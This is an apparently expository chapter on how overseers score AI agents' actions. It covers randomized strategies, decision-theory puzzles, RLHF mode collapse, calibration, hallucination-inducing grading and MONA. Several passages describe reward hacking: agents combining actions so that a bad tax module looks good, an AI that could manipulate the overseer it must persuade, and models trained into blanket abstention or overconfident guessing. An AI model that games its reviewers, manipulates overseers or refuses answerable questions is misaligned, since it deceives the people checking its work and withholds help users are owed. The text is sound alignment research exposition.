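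During training, R1-Zero began to write longer reasoning, check its work and explore alternatives, although nobody had taught it to. At one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that this kind of self-correction wouldn't have emerged if training had rewarded each reasoning step. That is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the training with step scores and changing nothing else.

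DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists DeepSeek's reasons for dropping them: general reasoning doesn't divide cleanly into steps, it is often unclear whether an intermediate step is right, and a learned step scorer leads to reward hacking and needs retraining. None of these reasons is that step scores discouraged detours, so DeepSeek's decision is only weak evidence that they do.

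When DeepSeek trained R1, it used learned reward models for requests without a checkable answer. It applied the helpfulness model only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning behind it. The harmlessness model scored the reasoning as well as the summary.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists automatic answer checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. It is less clear how much the strongest models of late 2026 also rely on step scores, because their developers disclose less about their rewards.

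For a math problem, rewarding only the final answer can be the same as myopic training. In *MONA*, a step ends only when the agent receives a reward or a response, so a long chain of reasoning and the answer that follows it form a single step. Byrnes describes a similar case in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, in which an AI could brainstorm for five hours, cut off from the outside world, before proposing to send an email, and the auditor would score only the email. The AI can then take any number of wrong turns in its reasoning without losing approval for them.

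The agent working on the tax module has to run the program to see what it has broken, and each response from the program begins a new step. A designer could let the agent work on an isolated copy of the shop, treat the whole session as one step and score only the finished module. The agent could then break the copy as often as it needed. But the reviewer would have to judge a much larger change at once, and the agent could combine many actions within the session to make a bad module look good.

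## Scoring randomized choices and advance commitments

A reviewer can inspect a finished tax module, but can't judge a player's strategy from a single throw in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always throws rock and another picks each move at random a third of the time, their throws look the same whenever the second player throws rock. But an opponent who knows both strategies can beat the first player every time and can only break even, on average, against the second.

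The second player's strength comes from the odds with which it chooses its moves, so an overseer has to know those odds before she can credit a move. Knowing them still isn't enough. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, each move of a player who mixes evenly is worth zero on average, whatever the opponent does. An accurate overseer therefore gives all three moves the same score, which leaves a learner no reason to keep mixing.

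### A driver who can't tell two exits apart

Randomizing can also help when there is no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar planning his trip home. The highway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (worth 0) and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he reaches a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

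Always exiting earns him 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he instead continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so he earns on average

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

Now suppose an overseer scores his two options at an exit, assuming that he follows this best rule at any later exit. Three trips take him on average to the first exit three times and to the second twice, so there is a 3/5 chance that he is at the first. Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 on average from the first exit and 1 from the second, which gives 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 as well. (Both scores are above 4/3 because they average over exits instead of trips, and every trip that earns anything passes two exits.)

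| Driver's rule | Average payoff | Score for exiting | Score for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Toss a coin | 1.25 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Always continue | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A learner that always takes the higher-scored action keeps switching between the two worst rules in the table, always exiting and always continuing. Under each rule, the other action scores higher.

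A learner that shifts its probabilities a little at a time does much better. Continuing outscores exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), which is positive when p is below 2/3 and negative when p is above it. The scores tie at the best rule, p = 2/3, and any drift away from it produces a difference that pushes the learner back. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. The total value of departing from a rule once equals the slope of the whole rule's payoff, so small steps toward higher scores increase that payoff.

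The overseer has to assume that the driver follows his actual rule. Suppose instead that she can tell the exits apart and scores each action by the best outcome still possible after it, the method that kept investing from being penalized in the take-or-invest game. At the first exit she gives 4 for continuing, because he could still go home, and 0 for exiting. At the second she gives 4 for exiting and 1 for continuing. He reaches the first exit at least as often as the second, so continuing has the higher average score whatever his rule is, and he learns to spend every night at the motel.

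Improving a strategy one choice at a time can also stop short of the best strategy. Imagine an agent that makes two choices and forgets the first before it makes the second. It earns 2 points for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and nothing for a mixture. If it currently goes left both times, changing either choice alone loses the point, so accurate scores for individual choices keep it there. Tewolde and colleagues note that finding the best strategy in such problems is computationally intractable in general, and their algorithms look for strategies that no single change improves.

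### Asking about an action or about the whole rule

Piccione and Rubinstein called their example a paradox because the best plan can look wrong once the driver is on the road. If he isn't allowed to randomize, he should plan to continue. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting seems to be worth 2, twice as much as the motel.

Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict if the driver reconsiders the whole rule at each exit, assuming he will follow the new rule at both. The only rule he would then keep is to exit with probability 5/9, which earns about 1.19. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They have the driver judge only his action at the present exit. A forum post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, points out that the best plan passes this test if he can randomize, but that no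 choice passes if he can't.

Raters can therefore evaluate the whole rule before the trip, or one action during the trip with the rest of the rule held fixed. Both methods lead to an expected payoff of 4/3, while evaluating the whole rule halfway through the trip leads to 1.19.

Piccione and Rubinstein include a proof that if an agent never meets the same situation twice in one run without knowing it, some rule that involves no chance does at least as well as any that does. An agent with a memory is therefore usually not in the driver's position and doesn't need to randomize. But Tewolde and colleagues list cases where designers want an agent to forget, such as when a medical assistant must delete patients' data, or when a safety test works only if the agent can't tell whether it has been in a simulation before.

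### When other people respond to the policy

The proof assumes that the agent's surroundings don't react to its policy, but they can. For example, if drivers know that a certain model of self-driving car always brakes, some will cut it off. A day-by-day comparison of careful and aggressive driving would miss this, because the other drivers wouldn't know which style the car was using that day. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a study of what agents learn when results depend directly on their policy.

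The name comes from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. In Bell and colleagues' simplified version, if an agent takes one box with probability q, taking one box earns 10q on average and taking both earns 10q + 5. Taking both scores 5 more for any given q, yet an agent that always takes one box earns 10, and one that always takes both earns 5.

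Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner keeps exploring, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, in which every action used has the highest value available given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. Small steps led to the best rule for the absent-minded driver because the difference in scores matched the slope of the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the scores leave out the predictor's response, so small steps also go in the wrong direction.

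In other cases the best policy is ratifiable, but the learner may still not find it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. The agent's best policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which saves it half the time. A learner that picks its top-rated action except for occasional exploration can't settle on this policy, because it always favors one city. A learner that chooses actions with probabilities based on their estimated values, and slowly becomes more decisive, usually settled on the best mix in a lopsided version of the problem.

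Even that kind of learner sometimes fails. Bell and colleagues built a three-action problem in which it almost never settles on a policy. They also had agents play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that picked each move with the same probability as the agent did. A loss counted as −10 and a win as 1. The agents that mostly picked their top-rated move cycled from one favorite to another, and the cycles kept getting longer.

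These learners received their rewards from their environment, but the theorem also applies to an overseer who scores each action accurately given the agent's current policy, because she supplies the same values that the learners had to estimate. An agent trained on those scores will break a commitment whenever breaking it scores higher at that moment.

### Whose decision theory governs

The overseer's ratings depend on which decision theory it uses, though. *Causal decision theory* rates an action by what it causes, while *evidential decision theory* rates it by the results to expect after learning that the agent took it. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time. An evidential overseer values taking one box at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both at 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. A causal overseer reasons that the contents are already fixed, so taking both is always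 worth $1,000 more.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, worked out what happens when the overseer and the agent follow different decision theories. If the overseer scores the choice without seeing how much money it produced, her theory determines the agent's choice, because the agent wants the highest score and the scores already reflect her reasoning. If she scores the money instead, the agent's theory determines its choice, because it has to work out for itself which choice leads to more money.

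Step-level approval can therefore protect a commitment. An evidential overseer who scores the choice alone teaches even a myopic learner to take one box, while the learners that Bell and colleagues studied, which were rewarded with money, end up taking both. Oesterheld points out that a score given before the results are known is less accurate, which may slow learning. His result covers single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation. He sets aside cases like the absent-minded driver, where the best policy and the best single action can differ.

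Changing the overseer's theory doesn't produce a random mixture either, because with a fixed score for each city, an agent in Death in Damascus always goes to the higher-scored one. The overseer can get a random mixture by scoring the lottery instead of the city. For example, she can give 5 to running a line of code that draws a city and then following the draw, and 0 to naming a city outright. She then only has to check that the agent doesn't draw again when it dislikes the result.

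### Demski's policy alignment

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, proposed a related idea in *Policy Alignment* (2018). An AI that learns a person's values would do what she would want according to her own beliefs, instead of following the usual plan of pursuing her goals according to the AI's beliefs. She would judge the rule "the AI takes this action when it knows these things" from her own position, before learning what the AI knows.

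Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in a box if it expects the AI to take half of the money, and $10 if it expects the AI to take it all. The AI can prove how much is in the box. Once it knows the amount, it always gains by taking everything, so the predictor leaves $10. A person who doesn't know the contents can see that the rule of taking half earns $500.

Not knowing the amount helps the overseer here, unlike in the case of the laser standard. If she read the AI's records, she would learn the amount too and approve of taking it all. Whether to show her the records depends on whether someone is predicting the agent's policy.

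In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would rather it didn't and it can't explain why. Demski replied that the owner would approve if she thought the AI's beliefs about lottery tickets were reliable, and that if she had good reason to think they weren't, she wouldn't want it to act on them. Demski's answer seems right as a general rule for AIs, but following it means losing the prize in Shah's case, where the AI does know the numbers.

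Shah also asked how such an AI could outperform the person. If it can do so only by explaining its plans until she agrees, it is aligned to something it can manipulate. Demski answered that it could search through far more plans than she could, or use any method whose conclusions she trusts more than her own. This leaves the worry about manipulation largely unresolved. Shah still favored such approaches for practical reasons, because errors in learning someone's values could be catastrophic.

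Demski first called his idea "policy approval" but dropped the name because it sounded too much like Christiano's approval-directed agent, which he considered different. Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's proposal, may find out what the AI knows before he rates an action.

### How RLHF narrows a model's answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its policy assigns a probability to each possible answer, but raters in RLHF see only individual answers. If a user asks for a random day of the week, "Wednesday" is as good a reply as any, and a rater who compares it with "Monday" can't tell that the model picks Wednesday far more often than any other day. According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time.

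Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. RLHF usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty for departing from the original model, with a weight β on the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so

score − β × log(new probability / original probability)

must be the same for every answer. It follows that the new probability is proportional to the original probability times e^(score/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof.

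If the original model tells two jokes equally often, the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1, the odds become e² to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring joke, or about 88% to 12%. With β at 0.02, the lower-scoring joke practically disappears.

Raters do have such preferences. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt and judged equally correct by raters. The raters tended to find the more typical answer, the one a model without this training would be more likely to write, more helpful. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of an answer's original probability, training raises that probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, a 60–40 split between two equally good answers becomes 69–31. When α is five times β, it becomes 92–8.

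Even perfectly fair raters wouldn't restore the balance, because two answers with equal scores keep their original odds. A 90–10 split stays at 90–10 whatever the penalty weight. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the loss of variety follows from the training objective itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about maximizing expected return in general, and rejects the common view that too little exploration or too weak a penalty fully explains the loss.

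### Measuring the loss

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to the model's odds for its next move and played the best reply. In a second game, the model hid in one of seven places and the program searched the most likely one. The table shows each 70-billion-parameter model's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

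| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even mixing | 0 | 71.4 |
| Original model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, trained on example answers | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, trained with preferences (DPO) | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Meta's own Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The trained models were easier to predict, especially after a win or a tie. Training on example answers already did a lot of damage in hide and seek, so raters' preferences can't be the whole cause. Asked for a random number from 0 to 10, Llama-Instruct picked 7 most of the time.

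Llama 3.1 is an old model, but newer ones have similar habits. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested systems including Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, and found that most models favored option C when the options differed only in their labels. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that, after preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, produce answers that all mean the same thing. That isn't necessarily a loss, since many of those questions have only one right answer.

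Lost variety can matter even when the user wants one correct solution. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes how training on checkable problems often makes a model better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts. The model has probably stopped trying some approaches that occasionally worked.

### Getting variety back

The easiest remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues prompted models to write five responses with a probability for each, and this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time. When a model listed US states this way, its stated probabilities came close to how often the states appear in a large collection of training text. Because this method puts the possible answers and their probabilities in a single response, a rater could see and score them together.

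GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward by giving a good but rare answer a bonus of β × log(original probability of a common good answer / original probability of the rare one). For the 90–10 split and a β of 0.1, the bonus is about 0.22, which makes the two answers equally likely. The researchers report more diversity with no loss of quality. The method works because the score also depends on how often the original model gives each answer, which whoever computes the score has to know.

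A heavier penalty for departing from the original model preserves variety only if the original model had some, and it can prevent the model from learning the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a heavy penalty with a method that keeps retraining a small model on different correct solutions it found earlier.

| Task | Method | Diversity score | Solved in at least one of 8 attempts |
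|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | Heavy penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replaying solutions | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | Heavy penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replaying solutions | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan the penalty was better on both counts, but on MathIR it kept somewhat more variety among far fewer correct answers. In experiments with tiny models, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a very light penalty has the opposite effect, raising the share of valid outputs to 99.6% while almost eliminating variety. Models of the same kind that stayed as close as possible to the full range of valid outputs produced valid ones only 43% of the time.

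There is a simpler solution for games and audits. As West and Potts acknowledge, ordinary software generates good random numbers, and an agent with access to a computer can use it. The overseer then has to approve of leaving a decision to chance.

### People who object to the trial but not to its parts

Some evidence suggests that people dislike randomized choices. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions. He can print them on every doctor's badge, hang them on posters in every procedure room, or assign patients at random to one or the other and see which works better. People often rated the trial as less appropriate than either policy, although they had no serious objection to imposing either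 one on everybody untested.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied in *The minimum mean paradox* (2019) that averaging alone can create this pattern. Suppose half of the raters rate badges 5 and posters 2, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3.5. If everyone rates the trial the same as the policy they like less, it averages 2, even though nobody objects to the randomizing.

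To test this, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had the same people rate both policies and the trial. Many still rated the trial below the policy they themselves liked less, which the averages can't explain. But Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) report that experiment aversion does not appear to generalize, so the effect may depend on the scenario.

On both accounts, raters are likely to penalize an agent that needs to randomize. A rater who judges a lottery by its worst part would give the absent-minded driver's coin toss 0, the value of always exiting, although it earns more on average than either fixed rule. But these studies asked about trials on people, and raters may not mind an agent that randomly picks which tax orders to audit.

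## Scoring hedges and expressions of uncertainty

Before an agent changes the web shop's database, it can save a copy. This takes a minute, and the copy is almost never needed. Saving it is a *hedge*, an action that gives up a little in most cases to avoid a large loss in a few. A reviewer who looks at one change that went well sees only a wasted minute. To score the copy fairly, she has to give enough weight to the rare failure.

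### The bridge that might collapse

Christiano gives an example in *Approval directed agents*, the Arbital version of his proposal. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Crossing is best unless the bridge would collapse, in which case a detour is best. Arthur therefore expects a score of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so he crosses.

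Now suppose Hugh scores each outcome by its value. With invented numbers, a safe crossing gets 1, the detour 0.9 and a collapse −1000. Crossing then averages

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −9.01,

and Arthur takes the detour. With these values, the detour is better whenever the chance of collapse is above about one in 10,000.

The problem arises only because the scale is crude and Hugh knows more than Arthur. If Hugh knew only what Arthur knows, he would rate the detour 1 as the best action. If he knew about the bridge but scored actions by their value, Arthur would still avoid the bridge. Christiano suggests that Hugh should probably change both things, by rating crossing highly only if Arthur *knows* that the bridge is safe and by penalizing a collapse far more than excessive caution. Christiano adds that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking. The auditor of the laser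 standard had the opposite problem, because she knew less than the agent.

An ordinary rating form can still penalize the detour. On a scale from 1 to 10, a reviewer might give a safe crossing 10, the detour 9 and a collapse 1. With a 1% chance of collapse, crossing averages 9.91, which beats the detour. The detour would need a score above 9.91 to come out ahead. If the form allows only whole numbers, the reviewer would have to give it a 10, the same as a safe crossing, even though it's slightly worse.

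### When staking everything looks best at every step

More accurate scores won't lead an agent to hedge if they measure the wrong goal. Suppose an agent starts with $1 and makes ten bets. It can stake any share of its money on each bet, has a 60% chance of winning each one, and gains or loses the amount it staked. If it stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by a factor of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per bet, more than with any smaller stake. A reviewer who scores expected wealth will therefore approve staking everything every time. But a single loss leaves the agent with nothing, and the chance of winning all ten bets is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

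| Share staked each time | Average wealth after ten bets | Wealth after six wins and four losses |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $6.19 | $0 |
| Half | $2.59 | $0.71 |
| A fifth | $1.48 | $1.22 |
| Nothing | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Even if this reviewer looks further ahead, staking everything still has the highest action value when the goal is expected final wealth, because each dollar the agent has after one bet can grow by the same average factor on the next. About six runs in a thousand end with $1,024 and the rest end with nothing, which gives the average of $6.19.

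For some people that is the right goal. A company that runs 1,000 such agents on unrelated bets and pools the winnings can expect about $6,190 per agent if they all stake everything, and only $1,480 if they stake a fifth. But if one agent is betting all of the company's money, the company probably cares more about a typical run. Staking a fifth gives long-run growth of about 2% per bet, the most that any fixed share can. It is also the best choice for someone who values every doubling of their money equally, because that person wants to maximize the average logarithm of final wealth.

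That goal is easy to score one bet at a time. Final wealth isn't a sum of separate gains, but its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors. Staking a fifth scores ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 for a win and ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for a loss, for an average of +0.02. Staking half averages −0.03, and staking everything averages minus infinity. Even a learner that maximizes only its next bet's score would therefore stake a fifth.

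Other goals require the overseer to know more about the run. If the agent has $1, needs $2 and has one bet left, it should stake everything, because no smaller stake can reach the target. If it only has to avoid ending with less than $1, it shouldn't bet at all. A human rater may also be too cautious, since myopic loss aversion can make a good bet look bad when she sees it alone.

### One answer can't show calibration

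Language models can hedge by saying how sure they are. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration can be measured only over many answers.

Suppose two assistants answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. One always says it's certain, and the other always says it's 70% sure. A rater who knows the correct answers might prefer the certain assistant when both are right and the less certain one when both are wrong. The certain assistant would then win seven comparisons to three, despite being overconfident. This is the same problem as in the bridge example, because the rater uses knowledge that the assistants lacked and records only which answer was better, not by how much.

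Penalizing the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result fixes this, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The assistant that always claims certainty then has an average penalty of 0.30, while the one that says 70% averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If an assistant states the same confidence every time, 70% gives the lowest average penalty. This rule rewards calibration even though it scores one answer at a time.

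### How raters and reward models treat hedged answers

The scores used to train models in RLHF appear to penalize hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had a public reward model score answers to questions about capital cities, using 30 ways of introducing an answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average. Emphatic wording, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", scored −1.86.

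In the preference data behind this reward model, the researchers found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters seem to dislike hedges rather than to like confident language. These differences are small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answer. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers also found that two models stated mostly high confidence after preference training, while their earlier versions used more of the scale.

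Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points for a small Llama 3 model on grade-school math, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation:

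reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (s − 0.5),

where r is the answer's score without its confidence statement and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 point above the recent average, stating 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward. If it scores 1 point below, stating 0.9 costs 0.8.

Both remedies improved calibration in the experiments, but the second formula doesn't directly reward accurate confidence. The reward is linear in s, so a model that fully maximized it would state 1 whenever it expected an above-average score and 0 whenever it expected a below-average one, never an intermediate value such as 0.7. The squared penalty avoids this but requires a known correct answer, and Leng and colleagues wanted a method that works without one.

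Users are worse off when an AI stops hedging. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, people relied on about 90% of an AI's plain or emphatic answers and looked up about 90% of its hedged ones. They evidently took unhedged answers to be certain.

In another version, people got feedback after each decision, and the AI gave five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 of 50 rounds. People decided correctly whether to rely on it in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the last 30, even though its wording by then perfectly indicated whether it was right. For another group, the AI instead gave five correct answers with needless hedges. That group did worse at first, at 66%, but reached 98% in the last 30 rounds. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that users recover more easily from unnecessary hedging than from false confidence.

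### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A grader can discourage hedges without disliking them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this scoring, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing beats admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

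Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers tune models to do well on such benchmarks, so a few separate tests for made-up facts won't remove the incentive to guess.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". Answering then earns on average

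p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering at the middle threshold and loses 1 point at the highest, where it should abstain.

This resembles Christiano's advice to penalize a collapse far more than a detour. The grader doesn't need to know the model's confidence and can score each answer alone. Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the threshold, because the harm from a wrong answer varies from one use to another. With the threshold stated, the model can adjust to it, and one model can be the best at every setting.

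The rule leaves out milder hedges. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so "sometime in autumn" would be true and somewhat useful, but it is neither a correct date nor an "I don't know". The paper acknowledges that three categories also don't capture other ways models can express uncertainty, such as omitting details or asking clarifying questions.

### What has changed since

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. To catch guesses, the model answers each question twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows average points per question. In the last two columns, errors carry a penalty of 1, which the instructions presented as partial credit for abstaining.

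| Model | Accuracy, answering normally | Accuracy with the check | Stated penalty, answering normally | Stated penalty with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score under the penalty, so a developer who wants to top a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would leave it out. Telling the models about the penalty also raised their scores. GPT-5, answering normally, averaged 0.05 when it wasn't told about the penalty and 0.18 when it was.

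The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they answered normally, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Some benchmarks now penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) cites Kalai and colleagues' argument and scores a wrong guess below an abstention. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, launched an updated version in October 2026. The score goes from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones gets 0. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is too low for a question such as how many people an elevator can safely hold.

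It's harder to tell what laboratories have changed in training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues against accuracy-only grading for a general audience, and the company's guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstains much more often than its earlier o4-mini and makes far fewer errors, though o4-mini is slightly more accurate. Google has also made progress. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate of made-up answers on the updated test among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

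### Rewarding empty caution

The condition about correct answers matters because a model can avoid errors by saying nothing. In mid-2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A designer who rewarded only low error rates would train an agent to decline everything. The combined score only partly avoids this, because a model that refuses every question scores 0 and beats any model with more wrong answers than right ones. When the benchmark appeared, the best score was 4.8 and few models scored above zero.

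A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is weighing its uncertainty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 0.75. Adding one line telling them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models apparently reacted to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold.

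Such caution can lower a model's score. When they had to answer, these models were right on 35 to 61% of the questions. With a threshold of 0.5, a model that is right 61% of the time averages 0.22 points per question by answering everything. If it answers only 9% of the questions, it can't average more than 0.09, even if it gets all of those right.

Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. They still barely responded to the threshold, so poor knowledge of their own abilities can't be the only cause. Larger models may do better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* found some response to the threshold, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's measured confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of abstention as the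 other factors tested, including question difficulty. But Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions with a threshold of only 10%.

Training with the penalty can lead to a trap like the one in the take-or-invest game. Suppose a model starts out right 30% of the time and loses 3 points for a wrong answer. Answering scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, while abstaining scores 0. The model may learn to abstain on everything before it learns which questions it can answer, and then it gets no further feedback on its answers. Moon mentions research in which reinforcement learning did lead to constant abstention.

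*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train one model to follow any stated threshold without defaulting to abstention. It describes an earlier attempt that failed, which the researchers involved blamed on training noise from varying the threshold across its whole range. Another team argued that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every penalty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer scores 1 − t, a mistake scores −t and abstaining scores 0. It warns that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

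A designer can also take the decision of whether to answer away from the model. In one of Moon's experiments, each model always answered and then estimated the probability that its answer was correct. A program adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers and released only the answers whose adjusted estimates were above the threshold, so raising the threshold could never lead to more answers. At a threshold of 0.5, this method clearly beat asking the models to abstain. But when Moon applied an adjustment based on one set of trivia questions to another set, the method did worse at 0.75 than asking. The questions used for the adjustment should therefore come from the kind of task the agent will face.

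## Letting the overseer look ahead while training only on the next step

Backing up a database or removing a tangled tax module helps later, if at all, so the score for either action has to account for what happens afterward. The agent could learn from the later rewards, but those can be wrong, and it would also learn any long plan that exploits the errors. Alternatively, the overseer can forecast the later benefit and include the forecast in the action's score.

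In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method built on this idea. Their paper, *MONA*, is about *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score through behavior its designers didn't want. The method is meant to prevent hacks that need several actions to earn the high score, even when the overseer can't recognize them. These hacks can be hard to catch because an early action can weaken the evaluation of a later one.

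### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA both add something for the future to the reward for the current action.

| Training method | What the agent learns to maximize at each step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] |
| MONA | r(s, a) + A(s, a) |

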